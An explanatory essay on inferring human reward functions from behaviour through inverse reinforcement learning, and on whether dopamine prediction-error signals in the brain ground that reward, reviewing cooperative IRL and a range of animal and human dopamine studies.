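# Inferring human reward from behaviour, and its basis in the brain's reward signals

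## The claim and the argument built on it

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns each situation, or each action in a situation, a number for how rewarding it is. Machine learning researchers developed the method to train robots and other programs on human examples, and economists and biologists use closely related methods. One reason for applying it to people is the claim that physical events in the brain signal reward and train behaviour. If so, a person's choices should provide evidence of what triggers those events.

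A woman buys a coffee on her way to work. One café is on her route and another is five minutes further on, and most mornings she walks to the further one. Someone who watched her for a month could conclude that something there is worth the extra five minutes to her, but couldn't yet tell what it is. The coffee may be better or cheaper, or she may like the walk. She may also have started going there while the nearer café was shut and never switched back. The observer would learn most from unusual mornings. If she stops at the nearer café when it rains, the walk has a downside for her, and if she changes cafés after a price rise, the observer can start to estimate how much money matters to her.

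An observer who only wants to predict what someone will do tomorrow can learn just what that person tends to do. Collette and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, call this imitation learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer uses the person's actions to infer what rewards are available, and can then choose differently if his own tastes differ.

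### Reward, value and choice

Reinforcement learning, the forward version of the problem, studies how an animal or a program can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. It usually models choice as a Markov decision process, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) treats as the common framework of the machine-learning and economic traditions. The process consists of states (standing at the corner, standing in either café), actions (stop here, walk on), the probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards, and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, so the past matters only if the state includes a record of it.

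A policy is a description of what the agent does in each state. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, with later reward counting for less. Writing $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for the discount factor,

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

An action's reward and its value can differ even in a simple case. Suppose a woman passing two cafés would get a reward of 5 from coffee at the near one now, or 7 from coffee at the far one a step later. Walking past the near café brings no immediate reward, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it has a value of 6.3, so she should walk on. With a discount factor of 0.7, the value drops to 4.9 and she should stop at the near café, even though her tastes are the same.

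Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from a policy, or more often from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions someone took in them. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring a reward function from a policy requires an assumption about how the two are related. That link is called the planner here, meaning whatever process turns a reward function into behaviour, including its mistakes.

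The simplest planner always takes the option with the highest value. It also fails at once as a description of anybody, because it implies that the woman goes to the same café every morning, and a single exception refutes it. The common repair is the softmax choice rule, under which she chooses better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in their value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

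$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter, which sets how strictly choices follow value. With the café values of 6.3 and 5, she chooses at random if $\beta$ is 0. She goes to the further café on 79 per cent of mornings if $\beta$ is 1, and on 98 per cent if it is 3. The observer works backwards from her choices to the values. From a rate of 79 per cent, the observer infers a gap in value of about 1.3 if $\beta$ is 1, but half that if $\beta$ is 2.

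Two explanations of the randomness in a person's choices lead to the same formula, the softmax rule. Economists suppose that the person always picks the best option, but that the observer misses part of what she is weighing, such as wet shoes or a meeting at nine. The softmax rule follows if those hidden parts have a type 1 extreme value distribution. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning tend to put the randomness in the agent, by adding a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward. Rawat and Rust doubt that this second explanation describes people, since they see no clear reason why anyone should care how varied her own policy is.

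### Four steps from the brain to a machine

With these terms the argument is short.

1. Signals inside the brain train people's choices.
2. What triggers those signals can be written as a reward function.
3. People follow that function closely enough for their choices to reveal it.
4. The function so recovered is what a machine serving them should pursue.

Step 1 is a claim about neuroscience. Here, a reward signal is a physical event in the brain that indicates reward or trains behaviour, as distinct from the mathematical reward function. The leading candidate is the firing of neurons that release dopamine, which resembles a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward someone obtains or newly expects and the reward she expected before. In the computational models that neuroscientists fitted to these neurons in the 1990s and early 2000s, reinforcement signals define the agent's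 goals. Each state has a number for how good or bad things are right now. A stored value function estimates how good or bad they will be in the future, and the policy uses those estimates to select actions. If the brain works this way, asking what a creature wants is nearly the same as asking what triggers its reinforcement signals, which makes step 2 attractive.

Step 2 is easy to accept. A first coffee at eight is more rewarding than a fourth at noon, so reward cannot be a function of coffee alone; the state has to include how tired she is and how many cups she has had. We can keep adding to the state more or less indefinitely, so it is hard to think of a pattern of triggers that would refute step 2 outright. But an observer on the pavement cannot see how tired she is, and each hidden variable added to defend step 2 makes step 3 harder to satisfy.

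Step 3 also allows her to be less than perfectly rational, provided the observer has the right model of how her choices depart from the best one. Random slips do little harm because they average out over many mornings, but a systematic mistake looks like a preference. If the further café has switched to worse beans and she still walks there out of habit, the observer will credit the coffee with a quality it no longer has.

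Step 4 is a claim about what a machine ought to do, and no amount of data on behaviour or neurons would establish it alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it into the form of a game with two players, a human and a robot. The human's reward function sets the score for both of them, but at the start the robot has no information about what that function is, so it does better by learning from her. The Future of Life Institute, describing Stuart Russell's version of the idea, uses a case close to the one above: a robot that observed a person's morning routine should discover how important coffee is to her, without coming to want any itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer the game as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine's values with people's. The definition takes the human's reward function as the measure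 of success, which means that it assumes step 4 and gives no argument for it. (Whether people would want a machine to serve whatever their brains find rewarding is a separate dispute.)

### Where the idea came from

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the inverse problem in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). His interest was partly scientific. Reinforcement learning might be a good model of how animals and people learn, but nobody can see an animal's reward function, so testing the model means inferring from behaviour what reward, if any, the animal is maximising. He also had practical reasons. A program learning a task from a demonstrator may do better if it first learns what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. And people can sometimes list the factors in a decision, such as speed and cost, without knowing how much weight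 each one carries.

Economists had worked on the same problem for years, and Russell cited them. In 1987, John Rust had extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to sequences of choices. Economists wanted the reward function, even though the policy is easier to get, because it let them predict behaviour under conditions that past data didn't cover. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over time, so records of who bought which car don't directly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues, in work that Rawat and Rust describe, estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then used them to compute how owners would behave under other taxes.

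*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms for inferring reward from behaviour. It named two uses for them: learning skilled behaviour from an expert, and finding the reward function that a natural system optimises. Ng and Russell illustrated the second use with a foraging bee. Modellers had assumed that the bee's reward at each flower was a function of the nectar there. Ng and Russell pointed out that a bee might trade nectar against flight distance, time, and the risk from wind and predators, and that it is hard to see how to set the relative weights in advance. They concluded that researchers studying animal and human behaviour, including human economic behaviour, must treat the reward function as unknown and find it by observation.

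Researchers have since made some progress on the bee example by observation. A team led from Oxford found that bumblebees choose flowers to maximise the nectar sugar they collect per minute, a single measure that combines nectar and time, according to the University of Oxford's *New study shows how bumblebees make decisions 'on the fly'* (2023).

Ng and Russell based the engineering use on a view they considered basic to reinforcement learning, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) uses driving as an example. A programmer writing the reward by hand would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, whereas recordings of human drivers already contain an answer. Arora and Doshi, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), expect a learned reward function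 to transfer unchanged to an agent with the same environment and goals, but only to be a useful starting point if these differ mildly.

Ng and Russell also saw the main difficulty from the start, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. One of these is the function that is zero everywhere, under which every behaviour is optimal.

### "As if" and physical reward

The claim that people act to maximise reward has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, people choose as if they were maximising some reward function, but nothing inside them has to correspond to that function. On the strong reading, a physical signal in the brain serves as the reward, and people choose this way because that signal trained their behaviour.

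Bees show how the weak reading can hold without the strong one. Menzel and Greggers found no evidence that foraging honeybees calculate rates of energy gain against energy spent, or the other quantities in models of optimal foraging, and they regarded such models as human intellectual exercises. The Oxford result is compatible with this, because an insect can collect sugar at the best possible rate by following a rule of thumb tuned by evolution or learning, without ever computing a rate.

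Inverse reinforcement learning needs only the weak reading. Its inputs are behaviour and a description of the environment, not brain measurements, so its results don't depend on what happens in people's dopamine neurons. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say only that they "think of" the expert as trying to maximise a reward function. They prove that their program will perform about as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) estimated rewards and discount factors from the paths people took through virtual-reality scenes. An artificial agent with those estimates reproduced human paths in scenes that were new to it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used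 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

But the weak reading holds for any behaviour. If an analyst sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that a person takes it, the softmax rule reproduces her behaviour exactly. Finding a reward function that fits therefore reveals nothing about her. Any information about her comes from restrictions the analyst imposes beforehand, such as a short list of things that may count as rewarding, and from success at predicting what she does in new situations.

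How much this matters depends on the purpose. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) distinguish between wanting to learn a task from an expert and wanting to know the rewards for their own sake. For planning routes, a wrong reward function is good enough if it gives good routes. It is not good enough for the four-step argument, because a machine that pursued the recovered function would act on it in situations where nobody had yet watched the person choose, and two functions that agree about every café she has visited may disagree there. Watching her in more places would help distinguish between some of the candidate functions. On the weak reading, if two functions still fit her choices equally well after all possible observation, there is no further fact that would make one of them correct.

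The strong reading would supply a quantity in the body to check the inferred reward against. Research on walking already has such a quantity. Engineers use inverse optimal control, a relative of inverse reinforcement learning, to infer from a person's gait what she is minimising, and *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) reviews evidence that people on a treadmill choose many features of their gait to minimise the energy they burn. Physiologists can measure that energy separately, from the oxygen a walker consumes, and so find out whether an inference from her movements is wrong.

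Two studies of horses that Russell cited in 1998 show what such measurements can change. Hoyt and Taylor found in 1981 that a horse's natural gait at any speed is the one that uses the least energy, which suggests that horses minimise energy use. Ten years later, Farley and Taylor found that the force on a horse's muscles, tendons and bones triggers the change from trot to gallop. Horses carrying weights changed gait at a lower speed but at the same level of force. Someone who had watched only unburdened horses would have had little reason to suspect that force was the trigger.

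## How dopamine signals are thought to shape choices

Step 1 of the argument rests mainly on brief changes in the firing of dopamine neurons. Most of these cells are in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres release some dopamine in the frontal cortex and much more in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps select actions.

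Suppose a monkey sees a light, touches a lever and gets an unexpected drop of juice. On the standard account, its dopamine neurons fire a short burst, which releases dopamine across much of the striatum at once. The dopamine fibres end on the same small spines of striatal cells as fibres from the cortex, some of which the light has activated. Dopamine strengthens the cortical connections that were active just before it arrived. The next time the light comes on, the cells that promote touching the lever respond a little more strongly, so the monkey is more likely to touch it. When an outcome is worse than expected, the dopamine neurons fire less than usual and the same connections weaken.

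Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) set out most of this account in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. The change in the connections has the least direct evidence, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a 2023 review, still treats it as a hypothesis that needs detailed testing. Some recordings are consistent with it, including those in *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons* (Daw, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which followed mice as they learned within a single session which cues came with a reward. Striatal cells with the D1 type of dopamine receptor came to distinguish the cues in step with the animals' behaviour, while cells with the D2 type changed little. These results show that the activity of D1 cells changed with learning, but not that dopamine caused the change.

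### The prediction error

The size of the burst is supposed to match the reward prediction error. Schultz and colleagues took their formula for it from temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. When an agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$ on the way, the error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The agent then corrects its estimate of the earlier state's value by a fraction of the error:

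$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Including $V(s')$ lets the agent learn before any reward arrives. If a rat in a maze has already learned that a corridor is a poor one, for example, the error is negative as soon as the rat enters it, many steps before the dead end.

In this example, a cue comes on at unpredictable moments and juice worth 1 follows it, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. The cue's value starts at 0. The value of the time before the cue stays at 0, assuming nothing signals when the cue is coming. On the first trial, the cue causes no error and the juice causes an error of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, which raises the cue's value to 0.5. On the second trial, the cue causes an error of 0.5, and the juice is only 0.5 better than predicted. On the fourth trial, the experimenter withholds the juice.

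| Trial | Cue's value beforehand | Error at the cue | Error at the juice | Cue's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The monkeys' dopamine neurons behaved in much the same way. Before training, they fired in a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired at the light instead, and the juice no longer had any effect. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Each of these responses appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons. Juice that came half a second early or late brought the burst back. Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*,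 have since measured the same shift from reward to cue in healthy people.

An animal could choose actions using little more than this dopamine signal. Schultz and colleagues describe a rule in which the animal continues its current action while the prediction error is positive and otherwise picks a new action at random. Simulated bees that follow this rule forage much as real bees do on flowers with variable nectar. However, the signal is a single number and does not distinguish between types of reward. The neurons responded alike to a piece of apple and a drop of juice, and Schultz and colleagues point out that an agent relying only on this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

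### Stimulating the neurons

Recordings can't establish that dopamine bursts cause learning, since many things in the brain may rise and fall with surprise. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a 2017 review, notes that the evidence was largely correlational until the 2010s. Optogenetics then allowed researchers to test for causation. They use a virus to make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then switch them on or off for a fraction of a second through an optical fibre.

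The best-known test builds on an older finding called blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light and gives the same food, the rat learns nothing about the sound. In the equation, the error is zero because the light already predicts the food, so no learning occurs. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues added an artificial error by stimulating rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the added cue. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the study an instant classic. Stimulation also affects choice directly. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a 2019 review, describes work in which monkeys saw one picture before juice and another before juice plus dopamine stimulation. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, they came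 to prefer the picture that preceded the stimulation.

Neither result shows whether the burst signals a prediction error or the reward itself. In the equation, adding a burst to $\delta$ has exactly the same effect as increasing $r$, so the rats may have learned because the food seemed better. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses an experiment that separated these explanations and favoured prediction error.

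There is also some doubt about what the animals learn. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments from 2020 in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons when a natural prediction error would occur. The rats learned which event followed which, whether or not the later event was a reward, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. If this holds generally, dopamine can help an animal learn a fact about the world without making it want anything more.

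### Looking back from the reward

The most sustained challenge to the standard account comes from Vijay Mohan Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco. In 2022 Jeong and colleagues there proposed that animals learn by looking backwards. The usual question is how likely a reward is, given the cue. Theirs is how often the cue came first, given a reward. If a tone precedes every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the forward probability is 10 per cent and the backward probability is 100 per cent. An animal that stores the backward figure can still work out the forward one by Bayes' rule:

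$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

In this theory, a burst of dopamine marks an event as important enough to search for its causes. Part of Namboodiri's objection to the older model is that it implausibly requires the brain to track the time since every cue that might later matter. Schultz and colleagues did give the cue a separate weight for each moment after its onset, and conceded that virtually nothing was known about how the brain might do this.

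According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, the 2022 study compared the theories in 11 experiments, and the backward-looking one better predicted dopamine release in all of them. In one experiment, mice repeatedly received sugar without warning. The classic model implied that the dopamine response would shrink with repetition, but it grew. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, ran the same tests with other prediction-error models and found that they could explain most of the data. He thinks Jeong and colleagues may have refuted one version of the model but not the whole class. Namboodiri agrees but objects that no single version captures all the results, and that animals cannot be using a different algorithm for each study.

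Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard has defended the standard account with experiments. In one, mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward, and the experimenters suddenly teleported them nearer to it or further away. Dopamine briefly rose after forward jumps and fell after backward ones, as expected if it tracks the change in value from one moment to the next. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a reply from that laboratory, argues that the backward-looking theory doesn't reproduce these responses. The theory also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a reward with a 90 per cent chance of arriving is omitted than when one with a 10 per cent chance is.

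Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested the theories by giving mice extra water after they had learned that an odour predicted water. Some mice received the extra water without warning, while others received it after a second odour. The first odour still predicted water exactly as before, but the mice given unannounced water licked less in response to it, and their dopamine response to it fell. The mice given announced water showed no such drop. A backward-looking learner should have cut its estimate in both groups, because a smaller share of rewards now came after the first odour. A temporal-difference model fits the results, since unannounced water raises the value of waiting between trials, so value rises less when the odour arrives. In the worked example, if waiting had a value of 0.3,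 the error at the cue on trial 4 would be 0.575 instead of 0.875.

The San Francisco group has a result that is equally hard for the other side to explain. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar half the time. They then stopped rewarding A until the mice ignored it. The memory usually survives this, and mice that simply stopped getting sugar after A relearned it within a few trials when the sugar returned. Other mice kept getting sugar after B while A went unrewarded. These mice relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40 per cent never did. The backward-looking explanation is that every reward not preceded by A weakens the link from reward back to A.

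In another group, the rewards after A stopped first, and the rewarded B trials came only in later sessions, in which A never sounded. The memory of A still weakened. The update rule given earlier doesn't predict this, because it changes $V(A)$ only when A occurs, and neither do the more elaborate prediction-error models that Jeong and colleagues examined. Switching off dopamine neurons for five seconds at each B reward preserved the memory of A, so dopamine mattered for this learning, but in a way that the simple equation doesn't describe.

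### How much each reward teaches

The learning rate $\alpha$ has no fixed value in the standard model, and researchers usually choose whatever value fits the data. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that it depends systematically on the time between rewards. They gave thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and then sugar water, in daily sessions of about an hour. Trials were 60 seconds apart for 19 mice, which allowed 50 pairings a day, and 600 seconds apart for another 19, which allowed six.

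The mice with short gaps needed an average of 94 trials before they licked in anticipation, while those with long gaps needed 8.8. A dopamine response to the tone emerged after 36 trials with short gaps and 3.6 with long ones. With gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, learning took 176 and 16.7 trials. In each comparison, making the gap ten times longer increased learning per reward about tenfold, so the total time to learn was nearly the same. Nine out of ten pairings in the short-gap sessions had added nothing. The pattern also held for tones that predicted shocks.

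The standard account can keep its prediction error unchanged if the learning rate $\alpha$ grows with the time since the last reward. The equation allows this growth but doesn't explain why it would happen. In the backward-looking theory, the proportionality follows from how rewards trigger learning, which counts in that theory's favour.

Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington, at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, suspect that dopamine itself sets the learning rate. They start from a result that doesn't match the worked example, in which the error at the juice soon approaches zero. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a 2023 study, measured the response to reward in the nucleus accumbens, the lower front part of the striatum, in mice. The response averaged 0.82 standard deviations over the first 100 trials and 1.16 over trials 700 to 800. The increase was not statistically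 significant, but the response showed no sign of the expected decline. In Dudman and Coddington's model, the animals adjust their policy directly, without first learning values, and dopamine controls how large the adjustments are. Paton thinks that this and value learning may both be right, in different parts of the brain.

### Learning or moving

An animal that expects juice also licks, leans forward and tenses. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) measured these movements with force sensors while they recorded dopamine neurons in mice whose heads were held still. Some neurons fired when the mice pushed forward and others when they pushed backward, whether or not a reward was predictable. Force and licking accounted for patterns that other researchers had attributed to prediction errors, including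 the effects of the size, probability and omission of reward. Stimulating or inhibiting the neurons changed how hard the mice pushed at that moment but did not affect learning. Bakhurin and colleagues conclude that these neurons control the vigour and direction of behaviour. If that were their only role, they would not train choices, and step 1 would need another candidate.

The stimulation experiments are hard to reconcile with the view that dopamine affects only behaviour in the moment. In Steinberg's rats, stimulating dopamine neurons with light changed how the animals responded to a cue later, when the light was off. In the memory-erasure experiment, suppressing dopamine didn't alter how mice licked up the sugar, but it changed how fast they relearned a tone in a later phase. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, lists older evidence that dopamine affects learning,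 including the finding that drugs or lesions that block dopamine can disrupt it.

Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that dopamine drives conditioned responses as well as learning. They compared dopamine with licking trial by trial in the 14 mice from the odour experiment by Qian and colleagues. On the last day of initial training, when there should have been little left to learn, a larger dopamine response to the odour was still associated with more licking. The average correlation was 0.33, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation, and across the whole of initial training it was 0.44. Licking also increased within a quarter of a second after spontaneous dopamine peaks between trials.

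Dopamine and licking could be correlated in this way without one directly affecting the other, since both may go up on trials when a mouse smells the odour more strongly. Hennig and colleagues simulated that possibility and found weaker correlations than direct control would produce. It also couldn't explain the dopamine peaks between trials, when there was no odour. But in the phase with a second odour, those peaks no longer predicted a significant rise in licking, so other signals may determine when dopamine has this effect.

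A direct effect would make it harder to infer rewards from behaviour. The mice that received free water licked less for an odour even though it was worth as much as before. If their licking followed the prediction error at the odour, an observer who treated licking as a measure of value would conclude that the water had become less rewarding.

### Ramps, and a circuit that subtracts

In 2013 researchers reported that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a fully expected reward. On the standard account, dopamine signals prediction errors, so it should not climb in this case. For example, if a corridor has a reward of 1 on the last step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the last three positions have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Value rises with every step, but the prediction error from the first of these positions to the second is $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$. Some researchers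 therefore proposed that dopamine signals value itself. The teleport experiment counts against that proposal, because a value signal would move to a new level after a jump and stay there, but the response to the jump was brief.

An error signal can produce a ramp in several ways. Dudhabhate and Costa mention that this can happen if an animal's sense of value rises so steeply near the goal that each step brings a bigger gain than discounting predicts. Another explanation assumes that the brain keeps two estimates of value, a fast one from a mental map and a slow one from habit, and that the fast estimate forms part of $V(s')$ in the error while only the slow one supplies $V(s)$. Early in training, the fast estimate already reflects the goal but the slow one hardly does, so the error grows as the animal approaches. Ramps should then fade as the slow estimate catches up. Consistent with this,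 Guru and colleagues found in 2020 that ramps shrank in mice with long training on one track and returned when the rewards at its two ends changed.

In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) propose a rival explanation, that ramps depend on the pace of events and appear when the wait between trials is short. Namboodiri is bothered partly by how easily defenders of prediction errors can adjust their model to fit ramps, and worries that the model "could literally fit everything". In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) still consider prediction errors the most useful framework, though Samuel Gershman has said he would drop it if the evidence were compelling enough.

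The strongest recent support comes from a study of the brain's wiring. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, from Uchida's laboratory, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) gave mice an odour and then, in place of a natural reward, stimulated the dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. Over time, D1 cells in the striatum began to respond to the odour, as they do when mice learn with water as the reward. When the researchers stimulated the D1 cells directly, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and, just after it, fell below their usual rate.

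If D1 cells carry the current value, the burst adds the value of the present moment and the delayed inhibition subtracts the value of the moment before, which gives $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$. The ratio of excitation to inhibition would then set the discount factor. Untrained mice showed the same response, so the circuit doesn't have to be learned. Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, says in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) that the result strengthens the standard model. Namboodiri replied that it doesn't rule out his own model, which also involves a difference between successive moments. Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist in Alabama, noted that the team measured facial expressions and hasn't yet shown that stimulating this circuit alters choices.

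### Rewards that change choices without dopamine

A second way a reward can change behaviour is by providing evidence about the state of the world. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) introduces this idea with the example of weekends. Most people behave differently on Saturday than on Friday because they know what day it is, not because they relearn the value of going to work every weekend.

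They trained 18 mice on a two-step task. A mouse first chose left or right, and the choice opened either an upper or a lower reward port. Each side led to its usual port on 80 per cent of trials and to the other port on the rest. In some blocks of trials, the upper port gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the lower one 20 per cent. In other blocks these figures were reversed, and in others both ports gave a reward half the time. The mice had to notice each change for themselves.

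These mice repeated a choice when it had led to a reward by the usual route, but tended to switch sides when they had reached the reward by the unusual route. Switching made sense because the other side was more likely to lead back to the port that had just given the reward. Simple reinforcement would instead have made them repeat whatever they did before a reward. After a reward at the upper port, their dopamine response on reaching the lower port on the next trial was smaller, even though they had learned nothing directly about the lower port. The mice seem to have worked out that one hidden fact, which port was currently good, determined what to expect at both ports.

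The next experiment tested whether dopamine caused the changes in choice. In seven other mice, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons on a quarter of trials. Stimulation just after a mouse chose left or right made it more likely to repeat that choice. Stimulation at the outcome, when natural dopamine responses were largest, had no detectable effect on the next choice. The data were about 21 times more probable if this stimulation did not affect choices than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons at the outcome, in another seven mice, also left choices unchanged, with odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of no effect. Both manipulations were strong enough to influence behaviour in other tests, where mice poked a port just to get the stimulation and avoided an action if inhibition followed it.

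To explain this, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a model with two networks. One represents the frontal cortex and learns to predict what comes next, which lets it track which port is good. The other represents the striatum and connected regions, and learns through dopamine errors what to do in each situation. Over long training, these errors teach the second network to go left when the upper port is good. After that, a single reward changes the choice by updating the first network's estimate of which port is good, without changing any connections. Stimulation at the outcome only strengthens the habit of poking a lit port, which does not affect the choice between left and right. Simulated stimulation in the model gave the same results as stimulation in the mice.

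The study limits what the standard account explains but doesn't refute it. Dopamine in these mice did look like a prediction error in many respects, and because the animals were already experts, it may have shaped their behaviour weeks earlier, while they were learning the task. Mice also make this kind of inference in simpler tasks. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), mice chose between two options whose quality switched at random, and models that updated beliefs about the hidden state best fitted both their choices and their dopamine release.

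The woman with two cafés can do the same. If she hears that the barista she likes has moved to the nearer one, she may go there tomorrow, even though she hasn't had a coffee there since the move. Her reward function hasn't changed, and neither has anything she learned through dopamine signals. An observer who doesn't know what she heard will have trouble telling whether her beliefs or her tastes have changed.

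### An error signal is not the reward

In the worked example, the juice is worth 1 on each of the first three trials, while the error it causes falls from 1 to 0.25. Someone who mistook the dopamine burst for the reward would wrongly conclude that the monkey was coming to like juice less and the light more. The two errors on each trial add up to the amount of juice delivered, even on trial 4, where they cancel out. But recovering $r$ from a single burst also requires knowing the values before and after it.

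Listing whatever makes dopamine neurons fire would not help either, because a reward function that gave points for everything on the list would include surprising sounds and bright lights. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats that were learning to predict one neutral cue from another, with no reward involved, and found that it followed errors in those predictions too. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, found that prediction error dominated the signal in the striatum, while dopamine in the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala depended more on how intense a stimulus was.

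The dispute over dopamine therefore matters less to the four-step argument than its intensity suggests, because none of the competing accounts treats dopamine as the reward itself. In Uchida's account, dopamine signals an error in predicting reward. In Namboodiri's, it marks events whose causes are worth finding, and in the others it sets the speed of learning or the vigour of movement. Step 1 can survive in a modest form, since stimulating dopamine neurons at the right moment does train choices, although some choices change without dopamine.

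Step 2 needs a measure of the reward that goes into the error, $\delta$. In 1997, Schultz and colleagues listed what a brain would need to compute $\delta$. The first item was access to a separate measure of reward, $r$, which their model took as given. Daw said in 2026 that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value.

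## Evidence from dopamine drugs and recordings in people

Nearly all the experiments in which dopamine changed later choices used rats, mice or monkeys. To alter dopamine in people, researchers mostly have to use drugs. Some drugs raise dopamine, such as levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Others imitate dopamine or block the receptors it acts on. Typically a volunteer takes a pill, waits for it to work and plays a game for points or small sums of money. The researchers compare the results with those on a placebo.

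*Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 68 such studies of dopamine and 39 of serotonin, all in healthy adults. Serotonin is another chemical messenger, and theorists often link it to punishment. The dopamine studies had about 2,300 participants in the drug conditions and as many in the placebo conditions. Each effect in the table is a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the drug and placebo averages divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the scores. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

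| Process | Raising dopamine | Raising serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, all measures | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) | 0.02 (−0.33 to 0.36) |
| Learning from reward, or sensitivity to it | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.40) | no clear effect |
| Vigour (speed or effort in pursuit of reward) | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) | no clear effect |
| Discounting of delayed or effortful rewards | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.35 (−0.67 to −0.02) |
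| Punishment, all measures | −0.06 (−0.26 to 0.13) | 0.22 (−0.04 to 0.49) |
| Learning from punishment, or sensitivity to it | no clear effect | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) |

The negative numbers for discounting mean that people became more willing to wait or work for a larger reward.

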